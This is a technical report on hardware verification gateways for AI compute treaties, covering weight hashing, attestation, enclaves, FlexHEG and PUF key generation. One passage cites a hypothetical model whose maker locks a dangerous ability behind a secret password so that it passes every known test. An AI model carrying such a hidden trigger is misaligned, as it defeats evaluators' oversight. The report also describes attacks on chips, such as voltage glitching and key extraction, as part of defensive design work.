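# Hardware security for AI compute verification gateways: secure enclaves, physical unclonable functions and start-up checks on model weights

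## What a verification gateway does and the security terms it relies on

A verification gateway is a device that an AI data centre's traffic or workloads must pass through, so that an outside party can check or limit what the operator does with the AI chips behind it. Researchers have proposed such devices mainly for international agreements on AI, in which each government would want evidence that the others are complying. Most of the components already exist in phones, games consoles and cloud servers, but the gateways themselves appear to exist only as designs and partial prototypes.

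Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that a large data centre in A will run only the AI models on a shared list. B wants proof, but A will not let B's engineers look inside the machines, which hold the models, the code that runs them and data entered by A's ministries and companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the sensitivity of such information, in some possible futures, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. B may also want to keep its test questions for A's models secret, because an operator who knows the questions can prepare a model to pass. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Under some agreements, each state would be both. They use the term "transparency-security tradeoff" for the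 problem that what A reveals to show compliance may also make A less secure.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declared and undeclared uses of computing power, and the gateway has to give B evidence about both. If A declares that its chips spent March answering questions with a listed model, B needs evidence that they did so and that they did nothing else that month. A gateway can help with both inside a building where every cable passes through it. It cannot reveal a second data centre that A has never mentioned, which B would need its intelligence services or a whistleblower to find.

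Nearly everything else has to stay hidden from B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) says that the prover (A) must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past the device, and the verifier (B) must not be able to extract the prover's proprietary information from it. A therefore needs its own way to confirm that the device sends B only what they agreed on.

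In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers using a list of permitted models to keep chips from running models that could carry out banned AI research. He gives a reason to prefer this to a list of forbidden models, which is that nobody can easily rule out that an unfamiliar model could do such research. He is less encouraging about enforcement, because proprietary hardware and software make it hard for a chip to prove which model it is running, and the closest precedent, the digital locks on media and software, has a poor record. Experts also disagree about whether hardware that states could use to check each other is feasible, and the estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

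### Recording, reporting and blocking

The same box could do three different jobs for B. One is to record traffic, letting everything through and keeping evidence for a later check. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of all the data entering or leaving the data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges give about 96 per cent, however much traffic there was. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also relies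 on random samples of recorded evidence, and lists deploying only whitelisted models among the rules that such a system could check.

The arithmetic depends on the facility detecting a false record when it reruns the work, which is not guaranteed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that the same model produces slightly different numbers on different hardware, so a comparison of results has to allow some tolerance. A careful cheat could try to keep false results within that tolerance.

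A gateway that reports outputs only the answer to an agreed question about a workload, such as whether a training run stayed under a size limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a check like this that keeps the run's actual parameters secret, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) extends the idea to auditors who test a model without direct access to it. For A and B, the report could be one line a day stating that only listed models ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how recent chips could already produce some of these answers. Both sides review a program, each supplies private inputs, and each learns only the result. The board doubts that the secrecy would hold against everything a state could attempt.

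A blocking gateway stops a forbidden workload before it runs. Harack and colleagues suggest that control over the chips could extend to a ban on any model with an unknown fingerprint. Blocking fits the agreement between A and B best, because B is worried about models that should never run at all, and even a little use might help someone make a biological or cyber weapon. But blocking also carries the most risk. A fault halts a data centre on which a hospital or an army may depend, rather than just losing some evidence as it would in a recording gateway. Whoever controls the list of known fingerprints could also stop work there deliberately. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. It would make sense to start with recording and add blocking once both sides have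 some experience of the equipment. The device's location also limits which of these jobs it can do.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

In practice, B wants to control a large file. A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the chips combine with every input. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

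Alterations are just as hard to see. Someone can change a few thousand of a model's weights without changing the file's name or length, and the model may still answer almost every question as before. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) warns of this kind of subtle change. Reading the weights does not help, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell from them what a model will do. Testing helps only up to a point. Harack and colleagues describe a model that might pass every known test even though its maker has locked a dangerous ability behind a secret password.

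A cryptographic hash makes the alteration visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a model from its hash. So A can give B the hash of a secret model in January, and in June, inside a facility that both sides trust, prove that the model in front of them is the January one. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the model is public, the hash can reveal which model A is running, because B can hash its own copy and compare.

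A matching hash shows that two files are the same bit for bit. It does not show that the model is safe, and it cannot reveal that two different files hold similar models. If an engineer rounds the weights to save memory, the new file has a completely different hash, although the model behaves much as it did before.

The list of approved hashes also needs protection, because an attacker who can replace a model file can often replace the hash stored beside it. Digital signatures let the gateway detect a replaced list. They use two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. The owner uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that document and that key, and the check fails if even one digit of the document has changed. A and B could each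 sign the list of hashes, and the gateway would accept only a list with both signatures. A signed list of approved hashes is called a weight whitelist. Linked keys can also be used for encryption, since anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes encrypting a model's weights this way for one particular device, so that no other device could decrypt them.

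### Starting the device and proving what it started

The gateway is itself a computer, and its owner could try to load different software onto it, mainly at start-up. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes start-up as a series of stages. The chip first runs a small program in its read-only memory. That program loads the firmware, which prepares the hardware. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and applications come last, including the one that loads an AI model. Each stage can check the next one. No earlier stage can check the read-only program, so both sides have to assume it is correct. A component that has to be trusted in this way is called a root of trust.

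In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. If someone has swapped the bootloader for an altered copy, the machine stops there. Measured boot stops nothing. Each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it, and the chip folds that hash into a protected register:

new value = H(old value, H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function. The final value depends on every stage and on their order, and software that starts later can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value. The altered bootloader would still run, but the register would end up with a value that B does not expect.

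B learns the value through attestation, in which the device signs a statement of what software it has loaded. The signing key belongs to the device's hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. Without the certificate, as Gloria Z points out, B would know only that some key had signed the hash. B also sends a fresh random number for the device to include in the statement, so that A cannot reuse an old one. Companies already use attestation to protect models on rented machines. In a scheme NVIDIA describes, a model stays encrypted until the hardware has proved the state of the protected region that will run it.

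### Enclaves, device fingerprints and casings

That protected region is a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a region of the processor that the hardware isolates from the server's operator. On an ordinary server, the operator controls the software underneath every program and so can read any program's memory. In a common version of an enclave, the chip encrypts data before writing it to memory. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled text, although the pattern of reads and writes remains visible. B's checking program could run in an enclave on A's premises, where A could not alter it unnoticed. A would want to read the program's code first, since an enclave does not limit what its own software does. Gloria Z gives the example of an assistant program in a rented enclave that sends every prompt to an outside company's model, so the prompts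 leave the enclave even though the hardware works correctly.

Attestation needs a private key that exists in only one device. A manufacturer can burn such a key into the chip. The alternative is a physical unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation serves as a fingerprint or yields a key. For example, some memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny differences between their transistors. The pattern across thousands of cells is nearly the same every time on one chip but differs between chips, and the chip can derive its key from the pattern whenever it needs one. Harack and colleagues discuss a more speculative version in which the enclosure around a chip is the PUF, so cutting into it destroys the key.

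Such an enclosure would be tamper-responding, meaning it erases its secrets when someone interferes with it, as a shop card terminal wipes its keys when a thief opens the case. A tamper-evident casing only leaves a trace for an inspector to find, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, so a thief may still get the secrets. Other equipment can also be tamper-evident. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, for example, proposes tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access, combined with attestation across a whole data centre.

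### The chain of dependence

With these parts, a gateway could hash each model file as the data centre loads it and compare the result with the signed list. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a prototype loader that makes a similar check. Its sample code appears to hash the file and then open it again to load it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) warns that if somebody can replace the file between these two steps, the check passes on one model and the machine runs another. Its remedy is to read the file once, check those bytes in memory and build the model from the same bytes. Keeping the file on storage that nobody can write to would also prevent the swap.

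A weight check is no more trustworthy than the software that runs it, since an altered loader could report a match for every file. B would detect the alteration from the chip's measurements, so trust in the software depends on trust in the chip. A chip with a hidden back door could supply the expected measurements while running different software.

Even if the chip is sound, A can defeat the gateway through its private key or its casing. If A's engineers extract the key, they can use an ordinary computer to sign valid attestations for a gateway they have switched off. If they can open the casing, they can probe for the key, or bypass the device with a cable without needing the key. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats physical security, with access controls and guards, as a prerequisite. If the casing is tamper-evident, someone from B's side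 must also inspect it often enough that A cannot complete an attack between visits.

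## Choosing where the gateway sits and which attackers it must withstand

B could ask for the gateway to go inside the AI chip, beside the chip, around a server, or on the cable that links the building to the outside world. A device close to the chip can observe more and is harder to bypass, but it takes longer to introduce because only a chip maker can change a chip, and a new design takes years to replace the old ones. B also has to decide which attackers the gateway must stop, since a company avoiding a licence fee will put in less effort than A's intelligence service would.

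### Four places for the gateway

The fastest option is to install new firmware on chips that A already owns. AI chips contain small processors that manage the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite reports that each Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) has 10 to 40 of these processors, one of which can access everything on the chip, including its memory. Firmware on these processors could count the chip's calculations and stop the chip unless a regulator regularly sends a new licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its performance.

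This requires no new hardware, so the cost is mostly engineering. But with secure boot, the chip's maker would have to sign the new firmware, and B would struggle to check what that firmware does on a proprietary chip. A could also put the chip on a workbench and disturb its voltage at the instant it checks the signature, which may make an unprotected chip accept altered firmware. Chips already have performance counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile operator because they were designed for debugging.

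A chip maker could instead build a separate monitoring processor into the chip or its circuit board, where it could read the chip's memory, instructions and traffic, and block any of them. An attacker would have to alter signals that never leave the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such a processor to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would stay useful for advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the makers started. Ansari uses an earlier estimate of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centres would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly backed the scheme.

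A and B could avoid much of that wait by sealing A's existing servers in an enclosure with the monitoring processor. The processor could plug into a spare slot or replace the server's network card. In the network card's place, it could inspect or block everything that passes between servers. It could also read the chips' memory, although A might fake those readings because they pass through other components first. Petrie and Aarne sketch a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They expect a simple tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years and a complete system within two to four, provided that it is easy to fit to current machines; otherwise, A and B would have to wait for the chip makers.

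Repairs are a problem for any sealed server. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and blamed hardware for 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open an enclosure every time a part fails, A can pass off tampering as maintenance.

The last option leaves the servers alone and puts the gateway on the network link out of the building, or out of a smaller group of servers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests groups of a few hundred chips for answering users' questions. Prompts, answers and model files cross that link, but most of what the chips send each other does not. Monitoring a training run would require a perimeter around the whole cluster, or devices fast enough for its much faster internal connections. A gateway on the link could stop a forbidden weights file from entering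 but could do nothing about a model already inside.

The working paper sets goals for this equipment, which is still being designed. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and take weeks or months to install. It is expected to use parts that are already on sale.

### The FlexHEG design

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a detailed proposal for a monitor next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* credits the original concept to David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of its four authors. The design has two main parts: a guarantee processor that checks what the chip does, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip.

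The guarantee processor tests the chip's work against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result, so the underlying data can stay on the device. It is small and simple enough for its makers to publish the whole design without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets. B's engineers could then compare scans of randomly chosen samples with the published design. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be fast enough to repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. It should be able to keep up with one of the 192 computing blocks in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and protection against voltage attacks. Three manufacturers could each supply a processor and the three could vote, although this gives a saboteur three chances to get a bad one into the machine.

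A guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside its data path may receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, which puts the processor on the data path so all data and instructions must pass through it. B then doesn't need to trust the AI chip's internals. For a weight whitelist, the interlock would be a natural place to hash a model before it reaches the chip.

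The interlock can also control which chips work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to, creates a temporary key for its own traffic, and sends an encrypted copy of that key only to those chips. Other chips cannot decrypt the traffic, so A cannot add undeclared chips to the job.

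Suppose the agreement also limits how much calculation can go into one model. One chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. To avoid this double counting, the interlock attaches to every message a log with a separate count for each chip, and the receiving interlock keeps the highest count it has seen for each one. Adding 2,000 and 1,000 then gives the correct total of 3,000. Even with a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

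A could still stop a run at the limit, export the half-trained model, and bring it back as if it were ordinary data. To counter this, the interlock could refuse unexplained data until its hash is several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a run ten times that size would take at least 30 months.

The checks have to keep pace with the chip's data traffic. An Nvidia H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 to and from neighbouring chips over NVLink connections, and 128 towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to 11 per cent of the chip's own, against 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for the network. Ansari calls it an open question how much routing everything through the guarantee processor would reduce performance.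 These rough figures don't answer it because they leave out delays.

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which carries the least traffic and can be supplied by companies other than the chip maker. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. An interlock on the card would miss those exchanges and have to rely on the memory readings that A might fake.

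The gateway with enclaves, PUFs and a weight whitelist seems to have grown out of several proposals. According to Ansari, Shavit proposed in 2023 that firmware save snapshots of a model's weights during training and hash them for inspectors. FlexHEG added the separate processor and the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne discuss making the enclosure a PUF, and using existing enclaves until more trustworthy hardware is ready. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes the whitelist of models but avoids relying on enclaves or PUFs.

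### How much of this exists

Ansari lists 20 hardware mechanisms, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates how feasible each is. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that the mechanism still needs engineering work but no basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build a "speculative" one.

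Physical inspections and export controls count as deployable. Software that checks a chip's location and attestation built on commercial enclaves are near-term. FlexHEG, reliable on-chip counters and attestation that could withstand attack by a state require R&D. A lock that several governments must open before a training run can start is speculative. Apart from inspections, most of what a treaty would need is therefore years away.

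The ratings are Ansari's reading of the literature, not a survey of engineers, and he took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some of the evidence is also becoming dated. He rates enclaves lower partly because, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they could not cover a job spread over many GPUs. That was true in April 2025, but Nvidia had already suggested that its next generation would remove the limit.

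Ansari also sees a deadline, because governments can insist on new chip features only while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips. He thinks this leverage could be gone by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. If work began in 2026 and took five and a half to eight years, it would finish between about 2032 and 2034. That is a strong argument for starting with the network link or a retrofit, which do not depend on new chips.

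### Tracking chips today

The tools that companies already use check where chips are rather than what they compute. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia introduced one such tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use it, so that US Commerce Department audits can confirm which chips a provider has and where they are. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply.

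Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to legally require location checks, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply and let them choose the method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method researchers were discussing most. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

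The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that 100 to 500 of these servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, thought several dozen would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Both sums are tiny compared with the price of the chips. Industry groups still called the requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility review first, and some critics pointed out that major changes to a chip usually take two or three years. Supporters replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and one estimate was that the work could take as little as six months.

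Neither the tool nor the bill would let B find out which model is running. A chip can prove its identity from the right building while running a model that isn't on any list, and neither of the news reports on Fleet Intelligence mentions any check of workloads or weights. If A is the United States, B may also object to relying on an American company that reports to American auditors.

### Companies, armed groups and states

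Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" is meaningless without specifying the attacker. He first considers companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They would mostly attack the software, by changing weakly protected firmware or disguising one kind of workload as another. Signed firmware and secure boot can deal with much of this, and advanced chips already have them.

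Well-funded non-government groups, working in a country that tolerates them, could attack the hardware too. With commercially available equipment, they could disturb a chip's voltage or work out its keys from its power consumption. One alternative to FlexHEG places thousands of tiny off-switches across the AI chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that a circuit this small has room for defences against these attacks, whereas the makers of a single enclosure can concentrate their defences there.

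A state's laboratories could go further and rewire a chip with a beam of ions, or put probes on its internal wiring. Each chip takes skilled work, though, and Ansari thinks attacking thousands of them this way would be too expensive even for a state. He worries more about a back door added during design or manufacture, since it would reach every chip in the production run. Petrie and Aarne point out that A and B may both help to design the gateway. Either could steer the other towards an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular laser.

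Ansari concludes that the gateway does not have to be tamper-proof. Breaking it has to cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying the rules would, and an attack by a state has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot shut down a country's nuclear plants remotely and relies on inspections and records to detect cheating.

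This is a reasonable standard, but it depends on how many devices A has to attack. If every chip has its own enclosure, a secret training run could mean opening thousands of them. If one gateway guards the building's network link, A has to defeat only that one. The gateway therefore needs much closer guarding than a single chip's enclosure, but this is affordable because there are so few gateways to watch. Having many devices does not protect against theft, because a spy who wants a copy of a model may need to open only one.

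### Cheating in secret and in the open

A's government might break the agreement only if it thought that it could get away with it. Cryptographers call such a cheat a covert adversary. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes the idea from Aumann and Lindell, and gives the condition under which cheating does not pay:

chance of detection × penalty > expected gain

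Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to A, and exposure would cost A $50 billion in lost trade and a renewed arms race. To deter A, B needs a better than 20 per cent chance of catching the run. If each inspection independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding the tampering, five inspections give B a 22.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^5), which is enough.

The number of inspections B needs depends heavily on the penalty. If exposure cost A only $11 billion, B would need 47 inspections, and if it cost less than $10 billion, no number would be enough. A government that expects a decisive military lead from its secret model might well judge the penalty too small to deter it. The inspections may also not be independent, because A can practise on a copy of the gateway until it finds an attack that the usual inspection misses. Repeating that inspection would then not help.

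A could also blame an equipment fault. If A could explain away half of B's discoveries this way, B would need ten inspections instead of five in the first example. The working paper suggests testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

The speed of detection matters as well as its certainty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reports a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement holds under three conditions. Each side must detect the other's cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less. Both sides must believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and neither can regard victory as vastly better than the present balance of power.

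None of this deters a government that has decided to leave the agreement openly, and the hardware mostly just delays it. B would learn nothing new from a broken seal. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the AI chip before anyone can reach the rules or the keys. They also think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and a state that no longer needs to hide could put thousands of experts on the problem. A state that makes its own chips could build new ones without the gateway.

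A self-destruct mechanism also creates a risk for A, because B might find a way to trigger it. The FlexHEG design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. The requirements below combine the attackers Ansari describes with Petrie and Aarne's distinction between secret and open cheating. They also include B, because A has to treat B as an attacker too.

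| Attacker | Likely attack | What the hardware needs |
|---|---|---|
| Company evading a regulator | Changes firmware or disguises workloads | Secure boot, signed firmware and attestation |
| Well-funded non-state group | Disturbs the voltage or reads keys from power use | Voltage sensors, circuits that do not leak keys, and a hardened enclosure |
| State cheating in secret | Opens selected devices or plants a back door during manufacture | Tamper-evident enclosure, published design, and random inspections of both devices and sample chips |
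| State leaving the agreement openly | Breaks the enclosures on a large scale | Tamper-responding enclosure that disables the AI chip, and licences that soon expire |
| Verifier seeking secrets or a means of sabotage | Hides data in the gateway's reports or triggers a shutdown | Outgoing data that the prover can check, and a tamper response with no remote trigger |

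## Giving each device an identity: fused keys and physical unclonable functions

Inspectors from B can check and seal a box, but B receives its daily reports remotely. A valid signature on a report proves only that someone used a particular private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives an example from location checks. If a chip's owner can read its key and load it onto a second chip, the second chip can answer from a permitted country while the first works somewhere else. Even on site, an inspector who asks the gateway to sign a random number can confirm that it has the key, but not that it has the only copy.

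B needs to tell devices apart for other reasons too. The same paper describes licences that are each tied to one device by a permanent number, so that A cannot use a single licence to unlock a thousand chips. If each gateway has its own key and inspectors find that someone has drilled into one, B can reject that gateway's signatures and still accept the others.

The private key therefore has to stay inside one device, where even the owner cannot read it. B also needs a reliable record of which public key belongs to which device.

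### Keys burned in at the factory

Manufacturers usually store the key in a row of fuses, which are tiny links in the chip that can be altered once and never restored. The pattern of altered and unaltered links encodes the key as a number. If a factory computer generates this number and writes it into the chip, that computer could keep a copy. The chip can instead generate the number itself and burn its own fuses, so that only the public key leaves the chip.

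The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the chip's public key. In the arrangement Gloria Z describes, the fused key certifies other keys, called attestation keys, which sign the reports. B's software checks the report against the attestation key, then follows a chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root key, which is held by an office called a certificate authority. For the processors in most AI servers, B therefore has to trust AMD, Intel or Nvidia.

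Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify keys could produce valid reports of any software without having a chip. This makes the certificate authority a better target than the gateway. Extracting a fused key lets A impersonate one device, but controlling the root key would let it certify any number of gateways that don't exist. If the manufacturer is in A's territory, A's government might order it to cooperate. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on manufacturers based in one country would probably be unacceptable for a treaty.

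Another weakness of a fused key is that it stays in the chip when the power is off. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues note in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (2015) that permanent memory tends to be vulnerable to physical attack because its contents are so durable. A thief can take an unpowered chip to a laboratory and spend months looking for the key, with no sensors running. Designers could instead keep the key in battery-powered memory that loses its contents when someone cuts the power, but batteries and protective sensors add to the cost. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key at all.

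### From a power-up pattern to a key

The most common PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory found in almost every chip. As Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues explain in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, an SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so each one keeps the other's output steady. At power-up the loop holds no value, and the mismatch between its two inverters determines whether it settles to 0 or 1.

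Engineers judge the resulting pattern by its reliability and uniqueness. To measure reliability, they read the same device's memory many times and count how many cells change between readings, which should be few. To measure uniqueness, they compare two chips of the same design. About half the cells should differ, so that knowing one chip's pattern doesn't help in guessing the other's.

Suppose 5 per cent of cells take the wrong value at each start-up. That is far enough below 50 per cent to recognise a chip, but every bit of a cryptographic key has to be correct. If the chip used 128 cells directly as a 128-bit key, the whole key would be correct in only about one in 700 start-ups (0.95^128).

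The chip therefore needs error correction, which it prepares once during a step called enrolment. In a simple version, the chip chooses a random key and assigns five memory cells to each bit of it. Say the first key bit is 1, and its five cells have settled as 10110. The chip writes the key bit five times, as 11111, and compares the two strings position by position, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ (an operation called XOR):

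10110 XOR 11111 = 01001

It saves the result, 01001, as helper data and forgets the key. At the next start, the third cell comes up wrong and the pattern is 10010. The chip combines it with the helper data:

10010 XOR 01001 = 11011

Four of the five digits are 1, so the majority vote gives back the correct key bit. The vote fails only if at least three of the five cells are wrong. For n cells per bit, where n is odd, the chance of a wrong bit is

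P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n−i), for i from (n+1)/2 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cells out of n. The whole key fails with probability 1 − (1 − P)^128. With five cells per bit, P is about 0.12 per cent, and the key fails in about 14 per cent of start-ups. With 15 cells per bit, or 1,920 in all, it fails in about 2 per 100,000. Those 1,920 cells are only 240 bytes of memory.

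Designers often plan for worse conditions. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) assumes that 15 to 25 per cent of cells may be wrong and aims for a failure rate of one in a billion. A plain majority vote would need almost 70 cells per bit at the lower error rate and about 160 at the higher one, where the whole key would take about 20,000 cells. Designers therefore use more efficient codes, which protect many bits together.

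The calculation also assumes that every cell is equally likely to fail. According to *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020), a small number of cells settle at random each time the chip powers up. If three of them are in the same group of five, that chip will repeatedly fail to start, while other chips rarely will. The factory can reduce the problem by reading each chip several times during enrolment and skipping the unstable cells. It should also leave some margin, because transistors change as they age and a gateway may have to run for years.

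In the last step, the chip passes the recovered secret through a key derivation function, which turns it into separate keys for separate jobs, such as signing reports and decrypting stored data. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) recommends established methods over an improvised hash, citing the standard function HKDF and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The chip computes its public key from the private key, releases only the public key, and can erase the private key and derive it again when needed.

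### Leaks through the helper data

The helper data usually sits in ordinary memory, where A can read it. This is harmless if every cell is equally likely to settle at 0 or 1. From the helper data 01001, A can work out that the original pattern was either 10110, which gives a key bit of 1, or its opposite, 01001, which gives 0. Both are equally likely, so A learns nothing about the key bit.

The helper data still reveals a lot about the cells. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) gives the general rule that if a code spreads k secret bits over n cells, publishing the helper data can reduce secrecy by up to n − k bits. With 15 cells per key bit, losing 14 bits of secrecy leaves one, so the 1,920 cells contain just enough for a 128-bit key.

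If the cells are biased, less than one bit is left. Suppose 80 per cent of them settle at 1. Then 10110, with three ones, is four times as likely as 01001, with two, and A should guess that the key bit is 1. Using more cells per bit makes the key more reliable, but it also makes a biased key easier to guess. With five cells per bit, A's first guess at the whole 128-bit key would be right only about once in 2,000 attempts. With 15, ones outnumber zeros in 99.6 per cent of groups, and A's first guess at the key would be right 58 per cent of the time.

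Smaller biases do less harm. If 60 per cent of the cells settle at 1, the first guess succeeds about once in 21 trillion attempts, which is still far too often for a key that should allow one success in 3.4 × 10^38. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* reports that 49.87 per cent of the cells in its test memory settled at 1. By the same calculation, this bias would remove about one and a half of the key's 128 bits.

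However, an average near 50 per cent can hide a predictable pattern. *Impact of Orientation on the Bias of SRAM-Based PUFs* (2023) explains that memory often favours 0 or 1 at regular intervals, in a pattern that depends on its physical characteristics. If every odd column favours 1 and every even column favours 0, the average is 50 per cent, but anyone who knows the layout can predict much of the pattern. B's engineers would have to test for such patterns as well as count the 1s.

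Maes, van der Leest and colleagues (2015) warn in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* that an attacker can recover the key from the public helper data if the PUF has too little randomness, and they offer several ways to prevent this. One family of methods uses a technique from John von Neumann. The chip takes the cells in pairs, skips any pair whose values match, and uses the first cell of any pair whose values differ. Because 10 and 01 are equally likely when both cells have the same bias, the remaining bits are balanced. This takes more memory, since even an unbiased chip gets only one usable bit from every four cells on average.

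A can also change the helper data and watch whether the device still starts. According to *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices*, some error-correction schemes leak the key under this kind of manipulation. One defence is to derive the key partly from the helper data, so that any change produces a wrong key and A learns nothing from the failure.

### PUFs that answer challenges

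The first PUFs worked differently. Helfmeier and colleagues credit Pappu and colleagues with the idea and Gassend and colleagues with the first hardware version, both in 2002. Pappu's team shone a laser through a transparent token and recorded the resulting speckled pattern. Changing the angle of the laser changed the pattern, so one token could produce a huge number of patterns.

*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) calls a device like this a strong PUF. It accepts so many inputs, called challenges, that nobody could record all the responses even in weeks, and nobody should be able to predict a new response from old ones. An SRAM PUF is a weak PUF. A weak PUF accepts very few challenges, perhaps only one, and its response should never leave the chip. "Strong" and "weak" describe how many challenges a PUF accepts, not how secure it is.

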